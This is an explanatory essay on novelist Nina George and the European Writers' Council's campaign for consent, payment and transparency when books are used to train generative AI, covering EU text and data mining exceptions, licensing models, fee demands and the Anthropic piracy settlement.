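# Nina George on consent, payment and licensing for books used in generative AI

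## Nina George, the writers she speaks for and the copyright rule she opposes

Nina George is a German novelist and journalist who represents book authors in European debates over copyright and artificial intelligence. She speaks mainly for the European Writers' Council (EWC), a Brussels-based federation of writers' and literary translators' associations. Since 2021 she has campaigned over the use of books to build generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. She wants AI companies to ask authors before using their books, pay for that use, be held accountable for books they have already taken from pirate websites, and label machine-written books. Much of her campaign opposes two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive that let others copy books for automated analysis without asking.

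### George and the organisations behind her

George is best known for *The Little Paris Bookshop*, a novel about a bookseller who prescribes novels as medicine from his barge on the Seine. It has appeared in 36 languages, according to *Nina George*, Tsimitakis's 2026 interview for the cultural news site Creatives Unite. She was campaigning before she became interested in AI. European Forum Alpbach's undated biography, *Nina George*, records that she founded an authors' rights initiative in 2011 and started a protest against Amazon in Germany in 2014, which the Nobel laureate Herta Müller signed. Germany awarded her its Cross of Merit in 2022 for voluntary work in literary politics, according to her profile in the European Writers' Council's *EWC Board & Team*.

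George was president of the European Writers' Council (EWC) from 2019 to 2023. When her presidency ended, the EWC made her its first President of Honour and its Commissioner for Political Affairs, and the board that took office in 2025 re-elected her as commissioner. She speaks for the federation on policy and leads its AI task force with the Secretary General, Nicole Pfister Fetz.

Writers founded the EWC in Berlin in 1977 as the European Writers' Congress, according to the European Writers' Council's *Who We Are*. By September 2026 it had 55 member associations in 34 countries, with more than 260,000 authors writing in 37 languages, up from 46 associations and 160,000 authors in April 2023. The September figures come from the European Writers' Council's *Cultural and Creative Sectors in the Age of AI* (2026), a submission to the European Parliament's culture committee in which the EWC also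 claims to speak on behalf of Europe's 1.2 million book writers and translators. By the EWC's own count, only about a fifth of those people belong to one of its member associations. That is still a great many authors, but the share is a reason for caution when a paper states what "all authors" want.

George is also a political representative of Netzwerk Autorenrechte (the Authors' Rights Network), one of two listed in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The network was founded in 2016 and brings together 15 professional associations representing some 16,000 writers and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Volunteers do the work, and the network reported spending no more than 10,000 euros on lobbying in 2025.

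### How a book ends up in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. To build one, developers gather copies of a very large number of documents, including books, into a dataset. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, it uses those parameters to compute a probability for each possible next token.

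Training sets the model's parameters. Suppose a novel in the dataset contains the words "The bookseller untied the barge", and the model, given the first four, assigns "barge" a probability of 1 per cent. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the score. If the probability of "barge" rises to 2 per cent, the score drops to about 3.9. The program repeats this across the whole dataset, and the parameters gradually come to reflect its vocabulary, its grammar and much of its substance.

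A trained model contains parameters rather than a collection of books, but some passages affect those parameters so strongly that the model can reproduce them nearly word for word. The European Writers' Council's *Dictionary on Advanced Informatics (AI)* (2023), a glossary for authors, mentions this memorisation but puts more weight on an earlier step. Somebody has to copy and store a book to train a model on it, and according to the glossary, the copies stay in the database afterwards. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) likewise holds that training involves copying at several stages, beginning with web scraping, the automated downloading of pages. The question of permission therefore arises before the model produces any text.

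### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Copyright gives the rightsholder control over reproduction. The rightsholder may be the author, or a publisher to whom the author has transferred the right. Anyone else needs permission to copy the book unless a legal exception applies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which Article 2 defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition is broad and does not mention AI. The main legal dispute between the EWC and the AI industry is whether it covers the training of generative models.

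Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives, copy works for TDM. The copying must be for scientific research, and they must have lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription. They may keep the copies, under appropriate security, so that others can check the findings. A research organisation must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Authors have no right to refuse, and under Article 7 a contract cannot override the permission.

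Article 4 reaches much further, because it restricts neither the user nor the purpose. A company may rely on it to build a commercial product. Three conditions apply:

1. The company must have lawful access to the work.
2. It may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.
3. The rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine the work.

The third condition, in Article 4(3), is an opt-out, so the law permits the copying unless the rightsholder objects. George wants an opt-in rule, which would forbid the copying unless the rightsholder agreed. The objection, called a reservation, must take an "appropriate" form. Under the directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble), only machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions, are appropriate for works that are publicly available online. In other cases, a contract or a unilateral declaration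 can be enough.

A university whose library has bought a licence for a novel's e-book may mine it for a study of literary style, and the author cannot stop it. A software company that obtained the e-book lawfully may also mine it, for profit, until the rightsholder attaches a reservation. On an ordinary reading, a company that downloaded the novel from a pirate site fails the first condition, whether or not the rightsholder has attached a reservation.

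The directive provides no payment in any of these cases. Recital 17 says member states should not provide compensation for uses under "the text and data mining exceptions", in the plural, because research would do rightsholders minimal harm. That reasoning does not obviously apply to Article 4, where the user may be a competitor.

The European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026) blames the opt-out on the Dutch delegation, which it says pushed the rule through in the last stage of negotiations, "encouraged by the Microsoft Alliance". The paper cites no document for this. The EWC counts the anniversary from 7 June 2021, the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, although the directive took effect in 2019. Germany put its version of Article 4 into section 44b of its copyright act.

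Both exceptions must also pass the three-step test, which EU law adopts from international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The second and third steps matter most to the EWC because they depend on what happens to the market for books.

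Authors can still be paid under a copyright exception, through a collecting society. Such a society manages rights for many authors at once, granting licences, collecting fees and sharing out the money. In Germany VG WORT does this for writers, and much of its income comes from copying that the law permits in return for a levy. George's German network sends delegates to VG WORT's administrative council, so she knows the system first-hand.

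### What George has said, and in whose name

George took up the mining rules more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2021, while Germany was still drafting its law, Netzwerk Autorenrechte called for a duty to pay for mining and an easier way to object to it in *Gerechte Rahmenbedingungen für Text- und Data-Mining* (2021). George's own essay, *Artificial intelligence is pretty dumb* (George, 2021), came out in English that August, having first appeared in German in the yearbook of Das Syndikat, a crime writers' association. She wrote it alone, although the byline gives her title as EWC president. In it she called mining "a blessing to science and research" but objected to companies that turn it into products without asking or paying. The tone is amused more than alarmed. She did not expect machines to write bestsellers any time soon, and she imagined a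 "Human Written" seal for books only in the distant future.

In April 2023 the board of the European Writers' Council (EWC) published its *EWC Statement on Artificial "Intelligence" based on theft* (2023), which George signed first as president. An analysis, *The success of Generative AI in the book sector* (2023), followed in September. George and the literary translator André Hansen wrote it in German for Netzwerk Autorenrechte, and the EWC then translated and published it, so it can be mistaken for the council's own work. George and Hansen said developers had trained several well-known models on books taken from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies of books and papers, and named Library Genesis (LibGen), Z-Library, Sci-Hub and Bibliotik.

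They ended by calling for rules based on authorisation, remuneration and transparency. The EWC has since turned the initials into a slogan, the ART principle. Authorisation means the author consents before anyone uses the work. Remuneration is payment for the use. Transparency means developers disclose, title by title, which books they used and where they got them. In the EWC's recent papers, it also includes labelling AI output.

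George closed with the same formula on 4 June 2025, when she addressed a workshop of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. She spoke on behalf of the federation. The European Writers' Council's *EWC at the Workshop Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) records that the speech followed a resolution of the 53 member organisations at their annual meeting in Oslo, and that she opened it in their name.

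Her January 2026 essay in the Green European Journal is hers alone and ranges more widely. She worries about students who no longer read, chatbots flattening the way people speak, and what happens to a democracy whose citizens let machines write for them. A good part of the essay is about copyright, but she does not set out a licensing scheme.

In May 2026 the European Commission opened a review of the 2019 directive, which it announced in *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). The review prompted four papers from the EWC. It replied to a questionnaire on 29 May with its *DSM Directive Survey* (2026) and issued its anniversary paper on 1 June. On 1 July it published its answer to the Commission's call for evidence, *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors' Right* (2026), and in September it made its submission to the culture committee. All four are written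 in the EWC's name, though the anniversary paper quotes George as chair of the AI task force. The interview with Tsimitakis, published on 5 June, gives her own words, but even there she says "At the EWC, we say" when she discusses what a company should pay for a book.

George's texts and the EWC's overlap more than the bylines suggest. The questionnaire reply reuses whole paragraphs of the 2023 analysis, and at one point still describes the present as "the year 2023". The September submission repeats the January essay's description of AI as a "magnifying mirror" of existing troubles. Bylines are still the right basis for attributing a demand to George or to the EWC, because they show who takes responsibility for a text, but they are a less reliable guide to who drafted it.

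### The quarrel over words

The European Writers' Council (EWC) also objects to the vocabulary of the debate, arguing that humanising words make statistical software look like a mind. Its September submission asks members of parliament to say "development" or "programming" where the industry says "training", and to keep "works" for what humans make and "content" for what machines produce. A student who learns from a book owes its author nothing further, and in the Green European Journal George accuses technology companies of likening machines to human readers to avoid paying.

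The word "data" raises a more legal worry, because the directive lets anyone mine mere facts or data without permission, so a novel described as data sounds free to take. The EWC is less strict about this word, however, and itself prefers to describe AI as "data-based statistics".

The objection to the word "training" has some merit, because the word draws attention away from the copying. But a new word would not decide any case, because a court applying Article 4 has to ask who copied what, and on what conditions. George's side has not always been careful with its own terms either. The EWC's 2023 glossary used "training" and "self-learning" freely, and in the 2026 interview George cited ELIZA as a reminder that large language models have been around for decades. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that answered from hand-written rules rather than from training on books.

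## Consent before use, and who may give it

George and the EWC argue for an opt-in rule piece by piece, across several papers. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Building a generative model uses the books that go into it, in the sense of "use" that copyright controls.
2. No exception permits that use. Lawmakers did not write the TDM exception for it, and the exception would fail the three-step test if it stretched that far.
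3. Making authors object is a formality, which the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids.
4. Objections do not work in practice.
5. So only a yes given beforehand counts.

If copying a novel for training is reproduction and no exception covers it, the developer needs permission, just as a rival publisher would. Those two claims are enough on their own, and the points about formalities and practice are a fallback in case a court finds that the exception applies.

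### Whether the exception covers training

The claim that training uses books is the safest of the five. Even Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who rejects much of the rest, accepts in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves acts of reproduction. The EWC also calls generative AI "reproducing and imitating technologies". That description is hard to reconcile with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The case for consent does not depend on the description, because developers copy the books before the model produces anything, original or not.

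The claim about the exception is the most vulnerable part of the argument. In a letter to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the European Writers' Council (2025) recalled warning members during the 2019 negotiations that technology companies would use the exception to develop software that competes with authors. By its account, members replied that this was not the intention. This supports the claim about what members intended, but it also shows that a careful reader could already see how broadly the wording could apply, and that Parliament passed it anyway.

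The AI Act of 2024 is a bigger difficulty because it obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect reservations made under Article 4(3). The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* points out that, under the Act's recital 105, a provider needs authorisation to mine a work once the rightsholder has reserved it. Those provisions would be strange if Article 4 had nothing to do with building models. George's side can answer that some stages of building a model, such as collecting web pages, may count as mining while others do not. That is a respectable position, though narrower than the EWC's slogan that "TDM is not AI development". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also doubts whether the exceptions fit generative AI.

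German courts have reached different results on different stages of AI development. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, a music collecting society, against OpenAI. According to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and reproduced them without permission. The court held that the mining exception did not cover lyrics stored in a model. A month later the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of captioned images. LAION had downloaded a picture to check it against its caption, and the court held that the exceptions covered that copy. The two rulings are compatible, because a developer could lawfully copy a book to analyse it and still infringe if the finished model can reproduce it. That would help only authors whose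 books a model has memorised.

The EU Court has not yet decided the question. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian web publisher complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users. Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026. He called the training questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles, but he answered them for completeness. He concluded that, as a rule, the mining exception permits training (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He attached two limits. Developers may not use plainly illegal sources such as shadow libraries, and they must respect opt-outs (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). His advice does not bind the judges, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. It is still the most senior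 legal opinion so far on the EWC's central claim, and it goes against the EWC.

Szpunar also found that the three-step test does not change the result. Several legal scholars disagree. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* identifies three markets in which training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, including the market for training licences. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* adds the risk of "market dilution", in which machine output destabilises the market for the human works it draws on.

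Szpunar does not deny that authors lose money. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the opinion's economic premises, including that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. The disagreement is over which losses count. A missed licence fee is a loss only if the author had a right to charge it, which is the point in dispute. Competition from machine-written novels causes real losses, but Szpunar holds that copyright does not protect against competition as such. The EWC's best reply is that this competitor was built by copying the works it competes with. Schrepel also found that 18 of the opinion's 34 market premises cite no source, so a court that looked at evidence from the book trade could weigh the harm differently.

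### Whether an opt-out is a formality

Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Compulsory registration is the standard example of a formality. The EWC argues that requiring authors to object is another, because an author who does nothing loses control of the work.

The formality argument depends on the three-step test and adds little of its own. If a commercial exception with no opt-out would pass that test, lawmakers could have left the opt-out out of Article 4, as they did for research in Article 3, and it is odd to call the extra power it gives authors a violation. If such an exception would fail, Article 4 needs the opt-out to pass, and authors must take a step to keep a right that the treaty gives them without one.

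Precedent is mixed. The Berne Convention lets countries allow newspapers to reprint certain articles unless the right is "expressly reserved", so the treaty already contains a rule that depends on reservation. But in Soulier and Doke, a 2016 case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the EU Court held that an author's silence could count as consent only if the author had actually been informed of the coming use. No AI developer informs authors in this way. Developers can, however, rely on the exception in Article 4, whereas France had no exception in EU law for its scheme.

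### Whether opting out works

George's own argument against opt-outs is practical. She says in the anniversary paper of the European Writers' Council (EWC) that AI providers get round them because "there will always be a file without rights reservation", especially for books published before 2021. A reservation attaches to a file or a website, but a novel exists in thousands of copies. A printed book cannot carry robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Datasets lose their metadata as people pass them on. The EWC said in its 2025 letter that many books in the pirate collections at issue in lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI did carry an opt-out.

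Some ways of objecting online to AI training are improving, though they don't help with printed books. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid objection, and even a sentence in a website's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a joint robots.txt signal against training.

Bad opt-outs do not by themselves prove the case for opt-in, since they might only call for better opt-outs. A company that ignores objections will probably also copy books without permission under an opt-in rule. George's point does show that the two rules differ in who has to prove what. Under an opt-out rule, the author has to show that a valid objection, in the right form, was attached to the right copy before the copying took place, whereas under an opt-in rule the company has to produce a licence. That makes a large difference to an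 author who cannot see inside the dataset.

For now, the EWC still advises authors to opt out. Opting out does not mean endorsing the rule, and while Article 4 remains in force, failing to opt out may count as permission.

In July 2025 the European Writers' Council wanted lawmakers to state that generative AI falls outside the text and data mining (TDM) exception. A year later it went further and asked the Commission to remove the "non-applicable TDM exception(s)" altogether. The earlier demand was better. If the exceptions do not apply to AI, there is no need to remove them to exclude AI, and removing them would also harm the literary scholars and linguists whose mining George praised in 2021.

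### Four hard cases

Printed books are the hardest case for an opt-out rule. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, bought used books, had their spines cut off, scanned the pages and sent the paper for recycling. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a document describing a "hydraulic powered cutting machine". According to Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, a court has ruled the buying and scanning legal. That ruling was made under American law, but the practice would also be hard to challenge under Article 4, because the buyer of a second-hand book has lawful access to it. A notice printed on the copyright page might count as a reservation, since the directive accepts a declaration where a work is not online, but a novel from 1998 has no such notice. Its author also earns nothing from the resale, and would have a say only under an opt-in rule.

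A university may compile a research corpus under Article 3, where authors cannot object, and then share it with a company in what the EWC calls a "private partnership". This gives the company no new rights, because it still needs its own legal basis and must respect reservations. But authors never learn that the university has shared their books. An opt-in rule would make the transfer clearly unlawful, though authors would still need disclosure to find out about it. The EWC's anniversary paper names no university or company that has done this, so the scale is unknown.

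George says she is "baffled" that libraries and archives offer AI developers digitised out-of-commerce books, meaning books no longer on sale. Article 8 of the directive lets these institutions post such books online for non-commercial purposes. Selling or giving the files to a commercial developer is a different act, and George's reading of the law is the better one there. But once a library has lawfully posted a book on an open website, a crawler can also access it lawfully, and Article 4 applies unless someone has reserved the rights. Developers could therefore still obtain the books this way if libraries stopped supplying the files. An opt-in rule would also be difficult to apply, because many of these authors are dead or untraceable and cannot be asked.

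Open-access works raise the question of what counts as consent. A scholar who publishes under a Creative Commons attribution licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, provided they credit the author. By ordinary legal standards, that is prior consent. The EWC asks for more: consent that is "voluntary, informed and negotiable". A scholar who chose a licence in 2015, perhaps because a research funder insisted on it, was hardly informed about language models. If the EWC's standard applied to old licences, companies would need new permission for much of the material they now treat as free. The EWC would have to explain why a public licence no longer binds the person who granted it.

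### A directory, but not a register

The EWC is considering a directory, perhaps run by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), in which authors could record whether and how others may use their books. It would rely on identifiers such as the ISBN or the International Standard Content Code, which software computes from the content itself, so a book can still be matched after someone strips its metadata. The EWC rejects a register that protects only the books listed in it.

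An unlisted book keeps its full protection under a directory, but under a register developers are free to take it. This distinction is legally sound but could easily fail in practice, because a developer who finds a convenient central list may check nothing else. The EWC therefore also wants AI providers to build a system that confirms they have respected each opt-out, in whatever form the author made it. The Commission is finishing a study of a registry based on digital fingerprints, which it describes as a "complementary" way to reserve rights. If the registry stays complementary, it will be similar to the EWC's directory.

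### Who may say yes

One objection to an opt-in rule is that nobody can negotiate with millions of authors. Szpunar accepts that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs. The EWC answers that collecting societies could offer whole national repertoires, so a developer would deal with a few dozen bodies. Much then depends on the kind of licence.

| Licence | Whose works it covers | Can an author refuse? | The EWC's position |
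|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One author's | Yes, by not signing | Accepts |
| Voluntary collective | Those of authors who entrusted the right to the society | Yes, by withholding the right | Accepts, for authors who want it |
| Extended collective | Also those of authors the society does not represent | Only by opting out | Conflicts with its objection to opt-outs |
| Mandatory or statutory | Everyone's | No | Rejects |

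In 2024 VG WORT, the German writers' society, widened the licence that companies buy for copying texts internally, so that it also covers the use of those texts in a company's own AI systems. An insurer whose staff want a chatbot to summarise trade articles can pay one fee for this licence instead of negotiating with every rightsholder. If the law extended the licence, it would also cover journalists who had never joined VG WORT, until they objected. A statutory licence would cover them even if they objected.

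This model is limited because the licence does not let an outside developer build a public chatbot from the same articles, which is the use George is fighting over. The EWC concedes in its 2025 letter that societies in the book sector manage only secondary rights, which cover uses that follow publication, such as photocopying. That weakens its claim that whole repertoires are ready to license. A society's "voluntary" licence also relies on an opt-out if the society adds AI rights to its standard contract and treats members' silence as agreement.

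It is uncertain how many authors would consent. The EWC reports that in its own surveys over 50 per cent of members claim the right to refuse any use under any condition, and about 15 per cent are ready to license, given full control, transparency, limited uses and substantial payment. Its letter gives no sample size, dates, response rate or question wording, and the EWC offers the surveys only on request. A person can insist on the right to refuse and still accept a good offer, so the figures do not show, as the EWC claims, that most authors are "strictly opposed" to any use of their work for generative AI. But if the 15 per cent figure is roughly right, an opt-in rule would leave developers with far fewer recent European books, and the EWC should say so openly.

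### Payment without permission

George's side has not always put consent first. In a February 2021 paper, issued in its own name rather than George's, Netzwerk Autorenrechte wanted collecting societies to handle payment under the mining exception. By July 2025 the EWC was rejecting every mandatory licence. The change is partly due to circumstances, since in 2021 Germany had to adopt Article 4 regardless of authors' views, so payment was the most they could hope to win, and systems built through mining were not yet producing novels. Still, the EWC now considers it unjust to replace permission with payment through a society, which the network had found tolerable.

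Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, makes the main case for that older approach in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). He would charge companies a levy for offering systems that generate literary and artistic works, and have collecting societies spend the money on human authors. He argues that licensing at the training stage burdens European developers while their competitors train in more permissive countries. A levy on output would apply to every company that sells in Europe, wherever it trained its systems. It would also give authors money that might otherwise go only to their publishers.

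A levy is no remedy for an author who objects to the whole enterprise, but many others may gain more from it than from a veto. Schrepel, writing about press publishers and Google, points out that a party bargains well only if it can walk away with little loss and the other side cannot. A developer loses almost nothing when a single novelist refuses. Famous authors and large publishers could earn income from an opt-in rule, while most of the EWC's members would mainly gain the right to stay out, which has value but does not put them in a position to bargain.

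Consent and guaranteed payment can also coexist. A Belgian law gives authors who have signed away their rights a claim to payment from streaming and content-sharing platforms. Authors cannot waive this claim, and collecting societies exercise it for them. Advocate General Szpunar considers such a mechanism compatible with EU law in principle, provided authors can still authorise a use free of charge, but he objects to some details of the Belgian law (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). A similar claim for AI uses could be added to an opt-in rule, and it would protect authors whose publishers consented on their behalf.

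### What Parliament asked for and what the Commission answered

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss. Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes existing opt-outs as "often impractical" and calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. It proposes that a provider that fails to disclose fully be presumed to have used the work unless it can prove otherwise. It also calls for voluntary licensing and fair payment. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that industry representatives warned of crippling burdens on European technology firms.

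The European Writers' Council (EWC) welcomed the resolution in its *Stakeholder Roundtable on “Copyright and AI”* (2026), but Parliament did not adopt the EWC's central demand, an opt-in rule. Members still envisage rightsholders excluding their works, through a few standard formats that the EUIPO might manage. This would improve the opt-out, but the phrase "registered works" suggests a register, which the EWC opposes. The presumption of use would still shift the burden of proof, achieving much of what an opt-in rule would.

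In its reply, the Commission shares Parliament's aims but commits to little. It promises to examine the mining exceptions in its review of the directive and to explore measures on licensing and enforcement. It describes the opt-out as part of a "balanced" policy. Its call for evidence closed on 25 June 2026. It defers to the Court in Like Company v Google on the meaning of Article 4. The judges began deliberating in that case in November. If they follow Szpunar and declare the training questions inadmissible, the meaning of Article 4 will remain unsettled until another case reaches the Court.

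## Payment for use, and redress for pirated books already used

Claims over pirated books do not have to wait for the EU Court to interpret Article 4. Even Szpunar, who thinks the mining exception generally covers training, excludes shadow libraries from it. George wants payment for those books, and her side distinguishes two kinds.

The European Writers' Council (EWC) defined remuneration and compensation in its July 2025 letter to Parliament's legal affairs committee. Remuneration is payment by developers for using a work as input to build a system. Unusually, the EWC wants this to cover the author's labour time as well as the finished text. Compensation means damages, which the EWC links to output: damage to markets and reputations, fraud on public funds, lost tax revenue and falling social security contributions.

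In the June 2026 interview with Tsimitakis, George described three layers of redress. Developers would pay a licence fee for the works and labour time they used. They would also compensate for damage to the market, where bogus books crowd out human ones and translators, scouts and editors lose work. Finally, they would compensate for damage to society. If publishers switch to machine translation, she argues, translators can no longer pay into pension schemes and the state eventually bears the cost.

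The licence fee is remuneration, while the market and social damage fall under compensation. These claims would also need different claimants. An author can sue over a copied novel, but a shortfall in the pension system is the state's loss, and a tax would address it better than a copyright claim. A claim for market damage would conflict with Szpunar's view that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. The licence fee is therefore the only part supported by an ordinary copyright claim, and it is the only part George has priced.

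### Sixty thousand euros a book

In the interview, George asks for "60,000 per book as a minimum", on the principle that a provider must pay at least for the author's working hours. The European Writers' Council explained in September 2026 that an author in a salaried job would earn at least 60,000 euros a year for 1,000 to 1,700 hours of work. Since a book takes about 1,000 hours, the Council valued the labour in it at 60,000 euros.

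That follows only at the bottom of the EWC's own range:

- 60,000 euros ÷ 1,000 hours = 60 euros an hour
- 60,000 euros ÷ 1,700 hours ≈ 35 euros an hour

At 35 euros an hour, a 1,000-hour book would cost about 35,000 euros. This lower rate is more realistic, because a full working year is close to 1,700 hours, so 1,000 hours is about seven months' work. In effect, the EWC charges a year's salary for those seven months. It gives no source for the salary or the 1,000 hours, and elsewhere in the same paper it mentions "thousands of hours" for a manuscript, which would raise the price again.

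The stated price has also varied. In June 2025 George warned members of the European Parliament that "any license would exceed five digits", according to the European Writers' Council (EWC). Taken literally, that means at least 100,000 euros. In a letter less than six weeks later, the EWC gave "five-figure sums" as the minimum for using one title once, which could be as little as 10,000 euros.

The following totals illustrate the scale and are not estimates of a debt. Books3, the pirated collection that several developers used, has about 190,000 titles, which would cost 11.4 billion euros at 60,000 euros each. The EWC says the most profitable AI databases hold at least 7.2 million titles, which would cost 432 billion at the same price. This fits its claim that "hundreds of billions" in value have left Europe. At 35 euros an hour, the larger total falls to about 250 billion. The EWC does not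 show how many of the 7.2 million titles are European, still in copyright or distinct from one another. However, a price for one use of one title implies that every developer pays separately, which would multiply the total.

In the 2023 analysis that the European Writers' Council published, George and Hansen wrote that none of the twelve big text and image generators could cover its costs if everyone behind them were properly paid. In her June 2025 speech, George named her price straight after calling the right to say no the authors' "foremost position". The figure works best as a deterrent, which is legitimate under an opt-in rule because an owner may ask any price. It is a weaker basis for damages. EU law lets a court award the royalties an infringer would have owed had it asked permission, and a judge calculating those royalties will want to know what willing buyers pay.

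### Hours or sales

An author usually earns a royalty on each copy sold, however long the book took to write, and sometimes gets an advance, although the European Writers' Council reports that only 42 per cent of writers receive one. A novel written in six weeks can earn the same royalty rate as one that took ten years. If developers paid by the hour, a bestseller and a thriller nobody bought would earn the same fee if they took equally long to write, and slow writers would earn more than fast ones.

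The EWC replies that AI use "does not add value to a work". A foreign edition or a Netflix series brings the author sales and a wider reputation, whereas training a model on a novel brings it no buyers. This is a good argument against nominal fees, and the usual royalty is hard to apply because there are no copies to count. But the argument does not justify charging each developer the full cost of writing the book. A developer that paid 60,000 euros would not own the novel. The author would go on selling it, and ten developers would pay for the same 1,000 hours ten times. The sum is closer to what a developer might pay to commission a new book and own it outright, so it is more plausible as a maximum licence fee than as a minimum.

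The EWC is also asking for a change in competition law so that authors' associations can publicly advise on fees. The 60,000 euros is a political demand rather than a tariff until the law changes.

### Who used which pirated books

The evidence against Anthropic is the strongest because a judge ruled on it. In the summer of 2025, US District Judge William Alsup found that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites (AP, 2026). The sites in the later settlement are LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

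In the Green European Journal, George credits the Danish Rights Alliance and other researchers with proving that Meta built its Llama models on collections like Books3. Meta's own researchers listed Books3 among the first Llama's training data in 2023. The European Writers' Council adds that documents released in the lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta confirm that Meta took pirated books from sites such as LibGen or Anna's Archive.

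George is more cautious about OpenAI, which she says "very likely" took much of the text behind GPT-3 illegally. She counted 75 lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet by November 2025, but a lawsuit is only an allegation. The 2023 analysis and the EWC's 2026 questionnaire reply both wrongly list Google's BERT among the models built from shadow libraries. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and on BookCorpus, a set of free self-published books. Researchers had scraped those books from the website Smashwords, not from LibGen, though also without asking the authors.

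Totals from the European Writers' Council (EWC) need the same care. It often cites 7.5 million books and 81 million scientific papers, which is roughly what LibGen held, but this doesn't establish how much any one company used. In *The Threats by US AI Tech Oligopolies*, a resolution of 25 May 2025, the EWC still called this use "alleged", but George did not use the word when she addressed Parliament ten days later. The figure for Books3 has also grown, from 190,000 titles in 2023 to between 295,000 and "several million" in 2026, when the EWC counted it together with The Pile, the larger dataset that contains it.

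Many European authors have found their books in *The Atlantic*'s searchable online directory of LibGen. A match shows that the pirate library held the book, but not which company, if any, trained a model on it.

### What Anthropic paid, and to whom

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was lawful but ruled against the company on the piracy. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial over it, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

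The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put the payment at about 3,000 dollars per work, four times the usual statutory minimum of 750. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) published a more exact calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan. She subtracted about 122.5 million dollars in fees and costs from the fund and divided the rest by the 440,490 works that owners had claimed, which gives 3,127 dollars per work. If an author and a publisher both own rights in a book, they share that money. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, would be made in the week of 23 November.

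A book qualified only if it was on an agreed list of 482,460 works. It needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and Anthropic had to have downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi. It also had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

Rightsholders outside the United States could claim on the same terms as Americans, according to ClaimDepot's *Anthropic Settles Copyright Class Action for $1.5 Billion*. But European authors have little reason to register a book in the United States, since their copyright at home does not depend on it. If a New York publisher had registered the translation of a German novel, the English edition could qualify even if the German one did not. Newton Compton and other Italian publishers asked the court to widen the class, but it refused.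 George's prediction that American rulings would "not bring justice to European authors" was right for most of them, though some with American editions will be paid.

The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation, pointed out that authors outside the settlement keep their claims. But those claims are hard to pursue, because US law generally reserves statutory damages for works registered in time. The owner of an unregistered book has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits, and few lawyers would take on such a case for a single novel.

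The payment per book is about a twentieth of George's 60,000 euros. At her price, the listed works would have cost Anthropic nearly 29 billion euros. Her figure is still not absurd as damages, because an American court can award up to 150,000 dollars per work for wilful infringement. The judge accepted much less partly because the authors might have lost at trial. Owners claimed 91 per cent of the listed works and validly withdrew only 1,802. They may not have thought the price fair, though, since the alternative was to sue alone.

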